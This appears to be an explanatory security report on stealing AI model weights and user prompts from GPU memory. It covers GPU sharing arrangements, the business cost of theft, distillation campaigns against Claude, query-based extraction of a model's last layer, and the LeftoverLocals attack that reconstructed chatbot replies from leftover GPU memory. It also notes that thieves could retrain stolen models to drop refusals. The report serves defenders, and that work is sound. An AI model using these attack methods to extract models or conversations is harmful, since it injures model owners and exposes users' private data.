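# Theft of AI model weights and training data from GPU memory: exposure, protection and business cost

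## What GPU memory holds and what separates its users

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of calculations in parallel, and GPUs now do most of the arithmetic behind AI models. Each GPU has its own memory, separate from the main memory of the server it sits in (the host). A model has to be in the GPU's memory, or pass through it, before the GPU can compute with it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, make up most of what this memory holds, and anyone who has them and knows the model's design can run the model. The memory also holds the data the model is working on, such as training examples or customers' prompts. Most deployments leave all of this unencrypted, and many companies rent the GPU from a cloud provider, sometimes sharing it with the provider's other customers (tenants).

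Theft from GPU memory means that someone copies its contents with no right to them. The thief could be another tenant on the same card, an intruder on the server or an employee of the provider. Someone who can write to the memory as well as read it can also damage the model. To judge the risk for a given system, it helps to ask first what someone with access to the GPU's memory could read at that moment. The answer differs considerably between a GPU training a model and one serving a finished model to users.

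### Contents during training

Training repeats one step many times over. The model processes a batch of examples, the software works out how each weight should change to reduce the error (the gradients), and an optimizer, usually one called Adam, applies the change. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, its "moments". Because most of the arithmetic uses short 2-byte numbers, the software also keeps a more exact 4-byte master copy of the weights. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, add these up to 16 bytes per parameter, a parameter being one weight. For a model of 7 billion parameters that gives:

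| Content | Bytes per parameter | Size at 7 billion parameters | What a reader of it would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 14 GB | The model, ready to run |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | The effect of the latest batch on each weight |
| Master weights | 4 | 28 GB | The model at higher precision |
| Adam moments | 8 | 56 GB | What is needed to resume training smoothly |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB | |

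Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, applies the same count to larger models and gets 1,120 GB for 70 billion parameters and 6,480 GB for 405 billion. The 16 bytes per parameter are a convention, and real runs depart from it. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the master copy and gets a minimum of 12 bytes, or 840 GB at 70 billion parameters. Some software keeps an extra 4-byte copy of the gradients, for a total of 20. *Memory*, a case study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, lists 4-byte gradients but moments that take fewer bytes than usual, for a total of about 14. These differences hardly matter to a thief, who can run the model with only the working weights, an eighth of the usual total.

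On top of this come the activations, the intermediate results that the software needs for computing gradients. They depend on the input, so they are the part of memory most closely tied to the training data. Hugging Face estimates their size in bytes as

layers × sequence length × batch size × hidden dimension × (34 + 5 × attention heads × sequence length ÷ hidden dimension),

where the hidden dimension is the number of values that represent each piece of text inside the model. Take a common shape for a model of about 7 billion parameters: 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 heads. One training text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) then needs about 31 GB of activations, and one of 4,096 tokens about 104 GB. In practice most training software discards a large part of these results and recomputes them when the need arises, so a reader of the memory would find fewer of them than the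 formula suggests.

According to Hugging Face, recent training runs use 4 to 60 million tokens per batch. Meta's first Llama model used about 4 million out of a dataset of 1.4 trillion, and DeepSeek used about 60 million out of 14 trillion. One batch is therefore three or four millionths of the dataset, and it is spread over all the GPUs in the run, so reading one GPU's memory once reveals almost nothing of a large training set. Someone who wanted the whole set would have to keep reading for most of the run, or go to the storage servers instead. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand confidential contracts is more exposed, because a single batch can be a noticeable fraction of its dataset.

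How much of a model each GPU holds depends on how engineers divide the work. In the simplest scheme, every GPU has a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. Larger runs split these into shards, one per GPU, but the GPUs usually gather a layer's complete weights from each other before computing it. Each GPU therefore holds only part of the model at any moment, but the whole model may pass through it during a training step. Yang and colleagues keep the master weights and the optimizer's moments in the host's main memory and send layers to the GPU as it needs them. At one setting, a 14-billion-parameter model took only 15 GiB on an 80 GB card. In such a system, protecting only the GPU leaves the master weights in the host's memory unprotected.

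### Contents while serving users

A finished model needs no gradients or optimizer. Its weights take 4, 2 or 1 byte each depending on the number format, so 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes take 14 GB and fit easily on one 80 GB card. A trillion parameters at 1 byte take 1 TB, which requires at least thirteen such cards for the weights alone, and more once the operator leaves room for users' data. Training the same model at 16 bytes per parameter would take 16 TB, or two hundred cards. Size gives the largest models some protection, since someone who reads one card's memory gets only a fragment of the weights. The small models that many businesses fine-tune for themselves lack this protection because they fit on a single card.

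The rest of the memory mainly holds cached context. When a model reads a prompt, it computes a "key" and a "value" for every token in every layer and stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each word of the answer. *Ascendra* (2025) gives the cache's size per token as 2 × hidden dimension × layers × bytes per number. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, 32 layers and 2-byte numbers, each token takes 512 KB and a 10,000-token document takes about 5 GB. The formula gives an upper limit, because many current models share keys and values between attention heads and need less memory.

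Cached context is sensitive because it has an entry for each token of the user's text. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) notes that someone with both the cache and the weights may be able to reconstruct the prompt. The paper also notes that some services move part of the cache off the GPU to ordinary server memory or storage pools.

The KV cache also stays in memory after the request ends. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, divides the cache into blocks of typically 16 tokens. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, vLLM reuses the existing blocks. It clears the least recently used blocks when it needs space. Someone who can read the memory could therefore find text from conversations that ended some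 time ago. How long that text remains depends on how busy the server is.

All these blocks lie in one large buffer that belongs to one program, and the program's own bookkeeping, not the hardware, separates one user's context from another's. When a company buys access to a model through a provider's interface, its prompts sit in the same buffer as other customers' prompts, however carefully the provider divides its GPUs. The weights are no better hidden. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that PyTorch, the software library vLLM relies on for GPU memory, by default reserves large unbroken regions with a predictable layout.

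### Why encryption on disk does not help here

Encrypting the file that holds the weights protects them if someone steals a drive or copies a backup. To run the model, though, software on the host has to decrypt the file and send the decrypted weights to the GPU, because its circuits cannot compute on encrypted numbers. The decrypted copy stays in GPU memory for as long as the model runs, which may be weeks for a popular service. Encrypting the network connection does not protect this copy either, because that protection ends when the data arrives. Some newer GPUs offer confidential computing, a mode meant to shut out even the cloud operator, but the customer has to choose it and set it up.

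### Two kinds of memory

Most data-center accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100 and H100 with up to 80 GB, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Workstation cards and many cheaper cloud GPUs use GDDR, separate memory chips placed around the processor on the circuit board. NVIDIA's A4000 to A6000 cards use a version called GDDR6. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes these cards as popular in both workstations and the cloud.

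Both kinds of GPU memory store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory controller has to renew it. In GDDR6, it refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Rowhammer attacks exploit leakage between neighboring rows to change bits, and so far researchers have shown them mainly on GDDR6 cards.

The kind of card also limits how a provider can share it. According to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, which splits a card in hardware, is available on the A100, A30, H100, H200 and B200, all of which use HBM, and on a few recent workstation cards. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* lists its g5, g6 and g6e machines as lacking it. A customer who picks a cheaper GPU may give up the stronger ways of sharing without noticing.

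### The driver, page tables, the hypervisor and the IOMMU

The driver is privileged host software that controls the GPU. Ordinary programs must request GPU memory from the driver, which allocates it and limits what each program can access.

Page tables set those limits. A program uses virtual addresses, which have meaning only inside that program, and its page table maps each one to physical memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* (2026) that each process on an NVIDIA GPU has its own address space and page tables, and that a unit on the GPU translates each address as the program runs. If a program's page table does not include a neighbor's memory, the program has no address for it. But the page tables are stored in the same GPU memory chips as users' data, and anyone who can alter them or who controls the driver can reach everything on the card.

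A container packages a program with the files it needs. Containers on one machine share its operating system, including the GPU driver. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* warns that containers may be less well separated from each other than virtual machines are, and recommends that each virtual machine used for containers belong to a single tenant.

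The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. When a virtual machine gets a GPU, the hypervisor uses the IOMMU to confine that GPU to that machine's memory, as Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure* explains. This protects the host from the GPU, but it does not separate two tenants on the same GPU, because their reads of GPU memory never leave the card.

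### Ways of sharing a GPU

Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to place containers on servers, gives a whole GPU to one container unless an administrator sets up sharing. Administrators share GPUs to save money, because many jobs leave most of a GPU idle. NVIDIA developed the sharing methods below and is also the source of many of the claims about how well they isolate users.

Time-slicing lets programs take turns on a GPU. *Berth* (2026) measured turns of about 2 milliseconds at the default setting. During its turn, a program has the GPU's computing units to itself, but the other programs' data stays in memory. Each program has its own page tables and in normal operation cannot read another's data. However, nothing limits how much memory a program takes, so one tenant can use up what another needs. "Memory isolation" can mean either separating data or limiting memory use, so the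 vendors' differing descriptions can both be right. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is "no memory or fault-isolation" between the sharers, and AWS likewise warns that time-slicing gives no memory isolation, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* describes software-level isolation of address spaces. Protection against theft rests on the page tables, which depend on a driver that all the programs share.

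The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on the GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes their address spaces as fully isolated, but a fatal fault in one program crashes all the programs on that card. By default, only one user's programs can run under MPS at a time, and other users wait in a queue. An optional mode admits several users at once, which NVIDIA describes as "dropping isolation between users". *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users because a fault in one program affects the others. Google recommends it for cooperating processes that act as one application. The newest version can cap the memory of each container, according to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*. The cap stops one tenant from crowding out the others but adds no protection against one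 tenant reading another's data.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one card into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each has its own computing units, cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so the separation no longer depends on page tables alone. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites research showing that the instances still share the last-level cache for address translations, a small store of recent page-table lookups. Containers on different instances also use the same driver, according to both Red Hat and *PAGE404* (2026). A flaw in that driver can therefore break the isolation between instances even when the hardware enforces it correctly.

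A virtual GPU (vGPU) goes to a virtual machine instead of a container. Each vGPU keeps a fixed part of the card's memory until the operator deletes it. Every virtual machine runs its own guest driver, and a manager program on the hypervisor oversees them all. The vGPUs may take turns on the card's computing units, or each may have its own MIG instance. On two recent server cards, several vGPUs can take turns inside one instance. The term "time-sliced" also describes containers that take turns, but those share a driver and have no memory limit. NVIDIA rates vGPUs as having strong hardware isolation of memory, even when they take turns on the computing units.

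Providers also sell "fractional GPUs" that use software such as HAMi-core to intercept a program's calls to the GPU and enforce quotas on memory and computing time. This software works on almost any card, and *GPU-Virt-Bench* classes it as software enforcement without hardware support.

In whole-GPU rental, or passthrough, one virtual machine gets the entire card, so no other customer's program runs on it at the same time. Red Hat considers this the strongest of the common arrangements, but it leaves two openings. First, servers with several GPUs connect them through fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which may form one common network by default, so the provider must also partition them by tenant. Second, other customers use the same card before and after the rental.

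| Arrangement | What tenants share | What keeps their memory apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between containers | Computing units in turns, memory, driver | Page tables that the common driver sets up | No memory limit; one driver for all |
| MPS | Computing units at the same time, memory, cache, driver | Separate address spaces | One fault stops everyone; multi-user mode drops isolation between users |
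| Software "fractional" GPU | Much the same as time-slicing or MPS | Page tables, plus quotas in software | The quotas limit use, not reading |
| MIG between containers | Driver, last-level translation cache | Hardware partitions of memory, cache and memory paths | One driver for all |
| vGPU, time-sliced | Computing units in turns, manager on the hypervisor | Fixed memory allotment, guest drivers, hypervisor | A flaw in the manager affects every tenant |
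| vGPU on MIG | Manager on the hypervisor | MIG partitions as well as the virtual-machine boundary | As above; only on cards with MIG |
| Whole GPU | Often the server, sometimes the links between GPUs | No other tenant on the card; hypervisor and IOMMU guard the host | Unpartitioned links; earlier and later tenants |

Providers can combine MIG with time-slicing or MPS. Google recommends using time-sharing or MPS inside a MIG instance to get more use out of it, and NVIDIA also supports time-slicing there. AWS, however, states that time-slicing has no effect on MIG instances in its own service. A customer who is told only that they have a MIG slice therefore doesn't know whether anyone else is using it.

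### Questions for a cloud provider

Price lists seldom settle which arrangement applies. These questions usually do, if the provider answers them in writing and for the specific product:

1. Which GPU model is it, and does it have HBM or GDDR? If the model does not support MIG, any sharing has to use one of the other methods.

2. Can another customer's program run on the same physical GPU at the same time? If so, by which method: time-slicing, MPS, MIG, vGPU or a software quota? "Isolated" and "fractional" are not answers.

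3. If it is MIG, does one customer have the whole instance? If it is a vGPU, does it take turns with others or have its own instance?

4. Does the workload run in a container or in a virtual machine, and do other customers use the same operating system and GPU driver? If they do, every boundary depends on that driver being free of flaws.

5. If the customer rents whole GPUs on a larger server, has the provider partitioned the links between GPUs by tenant?

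6. Is error correction (ECC) switched on in the GPU's memory, and can the customer switch it on? Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards, and the provider that Lin, Qu and colleagues used for their smaller cards gave no option to enable it.

7. What clears the GPU's memory between one customer and the next, and when?

8. Which of the provider's staff can administer the host or the driver, and does the product offer confidential computing?

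9. For access to a model through an interface: do different customers' requests go to the same running copy of the model, and do they share cached context?

A customer with access to the Kubernetes cluster can check part of this. When an administrator turns on time-slicing through NVIDIA's tools, the GPU's product label by default gains the ending "-SHARED", and a "replicas" label gives the number of shares per card. The administrator can change the naming so that "shared" appears instead in the name of the resource that programs request. On Google's service, a label on each machine shows whether it uses time-sharing or MPS. AWS suggests comparing the GPU identifiers that two containers report. Matching identifiers mean both containers are on one card. This test works only on containers the customer can log into, so it can confirm that a company's own jobs share a GPU but cannot rule out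 an outsider's job on the same card.

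## What a rival gains from stolen weights or training data

How much a company should spend on protecting a model depends on what a theft would cost it. It can estimate that cost before it knows anything about attacks. Both the thief's gain and the owner's loss matter. The thief saves the money and time needed to build a similar model. The owner loses sales, the ability to charge more than its competitors, months of lead over them and the secrecy of its methods. The training bill is a poor measure of either the gain or the loss, though it is usually the easiest figure to find.

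### What the thief saves

Published training costs usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what companies spend on computing besides that run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax had spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs (about 12% without its Hailuo models), and Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume a GPU rental price and how efficiently the runs used the GPUs.

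Final training runs have become expensive too. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Salaries add to this: in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and that research staff made up a substantial part of the rest.

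Stealing the weights saves a rival the whole final training run, but only some of the work behind it. The weights are the product of all the developers' experiments, including the failed ones, and their dimensions reveal much of the model's design. But they don't record what the developers tried, which data they chose or how they scheduled the training. A rival can therefore run the stolen model, and even train it further, without learning how to build the next one. The saving also depends on what else the rival could use. If a nearly equal model will be free to download in four months, stealing one now saves the rival four months of waiting rather than $5 billion.

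Training data can keep its value longer than weights do, because a rival can use the same examples next year to train a better model. This includes real conversations with users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their own users and their own models into Anthropic's Claude, then trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic also describes resellers who record users' exchanges with American models and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories. The prompts in a GPU's memory may therefore have buyers even if nobody would buy the model stored with them.

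### How quickly a lead disappears

The owner's loss depends mainly on how long the owner would have stayed ahead without the theft. For the most capable models, the best available estimate of that time is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on an index of many tests to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release on November 4, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. The gap grows by one day each day until a better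 open model appears, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the leading open model, was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap across 17 benchmarks of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to what customers notice, since developers can tune a model to public test questions. An owner might reasonably assume a lead of three months in a cautious estimate and nine in a pessimistic one.

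A short lead can still be worth a great deal. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that many people keep paying for the most capable model because each new one makes further tasks possible, while tasks that an open model can handle become very cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the dividing line at tasks of about eight hours, below which both open and closed models are adequate. Customers with shorter tasks have little reason to pay extra for a more capable model, and a theft would change little about what they pay. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its model.

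### A simple estimate

These considerations give a rough formula:

loss ≈ monthly profit attributable to the lead × months of lead lost

"Profit" here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. A company's reported profit or loss can mislead badly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 alongside a "loss" of $80 billion, which came from revaluing notes after the company's share value rose. The attributable part is the profit that would vanish if customers could get an equally good model elsewhere. The company would keep the rest because of contracts, support and habit. The months of lead lost run from the day the thief can offer the model to the day competitors would have caught up anyway.

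Both cases here are invented. The first is a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies building the most capable models. It earns $600 million a month, close to Anthropic's average cash flow in early 2026, and attributes half of that to its lead. The second company sells contract-review software built on a free 7-billion-parameter model, which it fine-tuned on 5,000 contracts annotated by its lawyers. It earns $60,000 a month and attributes a third of that to the fine-tuning. A competitor would need about six months to collect and annotate as many contracts.

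| | Invented frontier laboratory | Invented contract-review company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | $600 million | $60,000 |
| Part attributable to the lead | $300 million | $20,000 |
| Months of lead lost | 3 | 6 |
| Estimated loss | $900 million | $120,000 |
| Cost of the final training run | $300 million (assumed) | $3 to $14 |

The last figure uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. Three passes over 5,000 contracts of 4,000 tokens each make 60 million tokens, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations. At the chip speed, efficiency and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, this computing costs a few dollars. The company's loss is thousands of times larger because nearly all the value lies in the lawyers' annotations. The laboratory's final training run cost a third of its estimated loss. If that run was a tenth of its research computing,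 as at OpenAI, the research computing as a whole cost $3 billion, more than three times the loss. Neither amount measures the damage, since the laboratory had already spent the money and still has the model.

The loss depends on how much of the laboratory's lead remains when the model is stolen. If someone copies the model two months after release, only one month of lead remains and the loss falls to $300 million. With a nine-month lead and a theft on release day, it rises to $2.7 billion. A theft before release could be even worse, because the thief might reach the market first.

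The loss also depends on who ends up with the copy. The table covers the case in which the whole lead disappears, as it would if the thief published the weights and any provider could offer the model. A single rival that quietly took a tenth of the business that depends on the lead would cost the laboratory $90 million.

The formula leaves out harm unrelated to a competitive lead. If the contract-review company's training data leaks along with its model, and its clients can claim $1,000 for each exposed contract, that adds $5 million, over forty times the loss from the model. For many small companies, confidential data will be the larger part of the risk, and they should estimate it separately.

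Preventing a theft is worth at most the loss it would cause multiplied by the chance that it happens. At an assumed 1% chance a year, that is $9 million a year for the laboratory. For the contract-review company, it is $1,200 a year counting only the model, or about $51,000 with the clients' claims included. The company can compare these amounts with the price of a dedicated or encrypted GPU.

### What a stolen copy is good for

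Someone with a working copy of the weights can use the model without an account, usage limits or monitoring for misuse. The owner can ban customers and tighten the filters on its own service, but it cannot recall a copy. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing than the original training. This matters most for abilities that a developer withholds. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Filters that run on Anthropic's servers would not have hindered someone with the weights.

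A commercial rival would first have to turn a raw copy of memory into a working model, and would then have a few months before the model lost its competitive advantage. It would also need many GPUs, because each copy of a very large model occupies more than a dozen and a busy service runs many copies. Getting that hardware could be a serious obstacle for a Chinese company. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023 and attributes part of that gap to the American advantage in computing capacity.

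Selling a stolen model openly would raise questions from customers and investors, and the original's owner could compare the two models' answers, though such comparisons can be inconclusive. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude in tests by Andon Labs, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

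A thief can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model for internal use. A company could use it to write code, or to produce training examples for another model that it then sells under its own name. An intelligence service that wants a hacking tool needs no customers, and a six-month-old model may be good enough. The estimate above counts only the owner's lost profit, so it leaves out the harm to others when a model has dangerous abilities.

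### Cheaper routes to a similar result

Researchers distinguish two aims in copying a model: fidelity and accuracy. A high-fidelity copy gives the same output as the original for every input, while a high-accuracy copy performs about as well on some set of tasks. Stolen weights give perfect fidelity. Most competitors would settle for accuracy, and they can get a good part of it without breaking into GPU memory.

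In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only queries to the ordinary paid interface to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer is a matrix that turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. Because all the scores come from those 4,096 numbers, after somewhat more than 4,096 different prompts each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this begins reveals the model's internal width, here 4,096. Standard matrix algebra then recovers the layer itself, except for a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

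Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the same layer of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Where the method worked, it recovered only a small part of the model. In the Llama example, the last layer holds 131 million numbers, less than 2% of the total.

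Distillation has since become the main concern. It means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude without permission, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, some of them much larger:

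| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but three American agencies support their account. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and say distillation is the core of their development strategy, shortening their timelines and lowering their costs. The agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million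 misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model gained from them. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company learning from the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic links to over 13 million exchanges, fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. At an assumed 50 cents per exchange, 13 million would cost only $6.5 million, less than a twentieth of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. Distillation is also hard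 to stop, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop it.

For the contract-review company, distillation is a more likely threat than a memory attack. A competitor could subscribe to the service, submit a few thousand contracts and train its own model on the answers. This would cost less than an intrusion unless the product were fairly expensive.

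However, distillation works only on models that a developer sells access to. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. Someone who wants an unreleased, restricted or internal model has to steal the weights or find an insider. Protected memory is therefore most useful for these models.

Hiring an engineer away from a competitor is usually legal, and the engineer knows which experiments failed and why, which the weights don't show. A bribed engineer can hand over the weights themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and physical intrusion. It also defines five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. RAND recommended keeping fewer copies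 of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using confidential computing while the model runs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adopted RAND's levels as a scale for how well the company should protect its models. The American agencies' 2026 advisory deals with the newer problem of distillation. Its three most urgent recommendations are to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers they receive and share intelligence between companies.

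RAND's advice about access also applies to small companies. An employee who can open the decrypted file can copy a 14 GB model in about two minutes over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection. If dozens of people have that access, the company should reduce the number before paying for better-protected GPUs.

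## Reading memory through leftover data, software flaws and side channels

An outsider who cannot open the weights file has to get the model, or the data it is processing, from a running machine. Three methods do this without changing the victim's memory. A program may find data that an earlier program left behind. An intruder may exploit a flaw in the software that keeps tenants apart. An observer may infer what the GPU is computing from side channels, meaning its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have recovered fragments of a model and almost complete chatbot replies from leftover data, while a software flaw can expose everything on a server. Side channels have revealed the designs of models, but full weights only for small ones.

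### Leftover data

When a program releases memory, its data stays there until something overwrites it. Operating systems normally clear a server's main memory before giving it to another program. GPU makers long prioritized graphics speed, and some of their products skip this step, so a new program can read whatever the last one left in its memory. Page tables don't prevent this, because they only control which program can use a piece of memory now.

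In the best-known case, the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw in GPUs from several makers in January 2024. *LeftoverLocals* concerns local memory, a small, fast store on the GPU chip where programs keep the numbers they are currently working on. The whole model is held separately, in the much larger HBM or GDDR memory. An attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU, as another user, app or container, and doesn't need administrator rights. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the attacker's program could copy about 5.5 MB of leftover data.

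Trail of Bits used this to eavesdrop on a chatbot. The victim ran a public 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. While the model computed an answer, the attacker's program repeatedly copied local memory, collecting about 181 MB per query. About 80 MB of this was weights, less than 2% of the model. That is far too little to run a copy, but enough to identify which public model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download it.

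The attacker reconstructed the replies from the model's last layer, which scores every token as a candidate for the next one. The layer's weights took about 128 MB, too much to capture from local memory, but the attacker had already downloaded them. Its input, a short list of numbers, took about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker multiplied the input by the weights, repeating the last step of the victim's computation, and obtained the next token of the reply. Doing this for every token reproduced the conversation with a few errors. Some tokens were duplicated or missing because the attacker's program ran at the wrong moment, and occasionally a related word replaced the right one, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

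Two conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack might be. Trail of Bits replaced llama.cpp's routine for the last layer with a more conventional one, though it says more complicated algebra would have given the same result without the change. The attacker also needed a copy of the last layer, which would not be available if a company had trained its own model and kept it private. If the company had fine-tuned a public model, the attacker might be able to use the public model's last layer, because many fine-tuning methods leave that layer unchanged. For such a company, the flaw threatens users' conversations much more than the model's weights.

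Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and contacted the manufacturers from September 2023 onward. The fixes came unevenly:

| Maker | Status in January 2024 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | None yet; AMD planned an optional mode that clears this memory between programs, which an administrator has to switch on |
| Apple | Some devices affected, including the MacBook Air with an M2 chip | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; the third-generation iPad Air also appeared patched |
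| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware 2.07, for some devices |
| Imagination | Google found some GPUs affected; Trail of Bits' own tests found none | Developer kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected, according to the makers | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in testing | None needed |

Most rented AI hardware comes from NVIDIA, so this flaw matters more to users of laptops, phones and AMD cards than to the typical cloud customer. But Trail of Bits points to earlier academic work that found leaks between programs on NVIDIA GPUs through several kinds of memory, and suggests that work may be why NVIDIA's newer products passed.

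A company can check its own devices by comparing their chip and firmware versions with the maker's security bulletin. It can also test them directly with programs that Trail of Bits released for several systems. One program fills memory with a known value, and a second, running under another account or in another container, looks for that value. On a rented card, a customer should run the test only between its own containers and search only for its own value, since any other data it found might belong to another customer. A clean result applies only to that card with that driver. The test also cannot show what happens to memory after the rental ends, so the customer has to rely on the provider to say when and how it clears memory.

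It is hard to check whether a theft has already happened because, according to Trail of Bits, GPUs neither block nor log reads of memory that a program has not yet filled. Developers can add code that clears local memory at the end of each GPU program, but the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may remove it as useless, and few tools exist for inspecting the compiled program. Most companies will find it easier to install the GPU maker's fix or move to hardware without the flaw.

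### Flaws in container tools and drivers

A flaw in the driver can expose far more than a few megabytes. If the driver mishandles a malformed request from a program, an attacker may be able to overwrite the driver's data or run code with its privileges. The attacker can then edit the page tables so that another tenant's memory appears in the attacker's address space. *GPUBreach* reached the same page tables by flipping bits, which depends on the weaknesses of individual memory chips, whereas a driver flaw is present on every machine with the faulty version.

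An attacker with these privileges may not need to read the GPU's memory, because anyone who controls the host can copy the decrypted weights on their way to the card. They can also copy other containers' files and passwords. This works whether the card uses HBM or GDDR, and MIG's hardware partitions don't prevent it.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has shown that a small supporting program can create the same exposure. The Toolkit runs on the host each time a GPU container starts, and puts the driver's files into the container so that programs there can find the GPU. It needs administrator rights on the host to do this, but it also has to process the container image (the package of files from which the container starts), which may come from a stranger.

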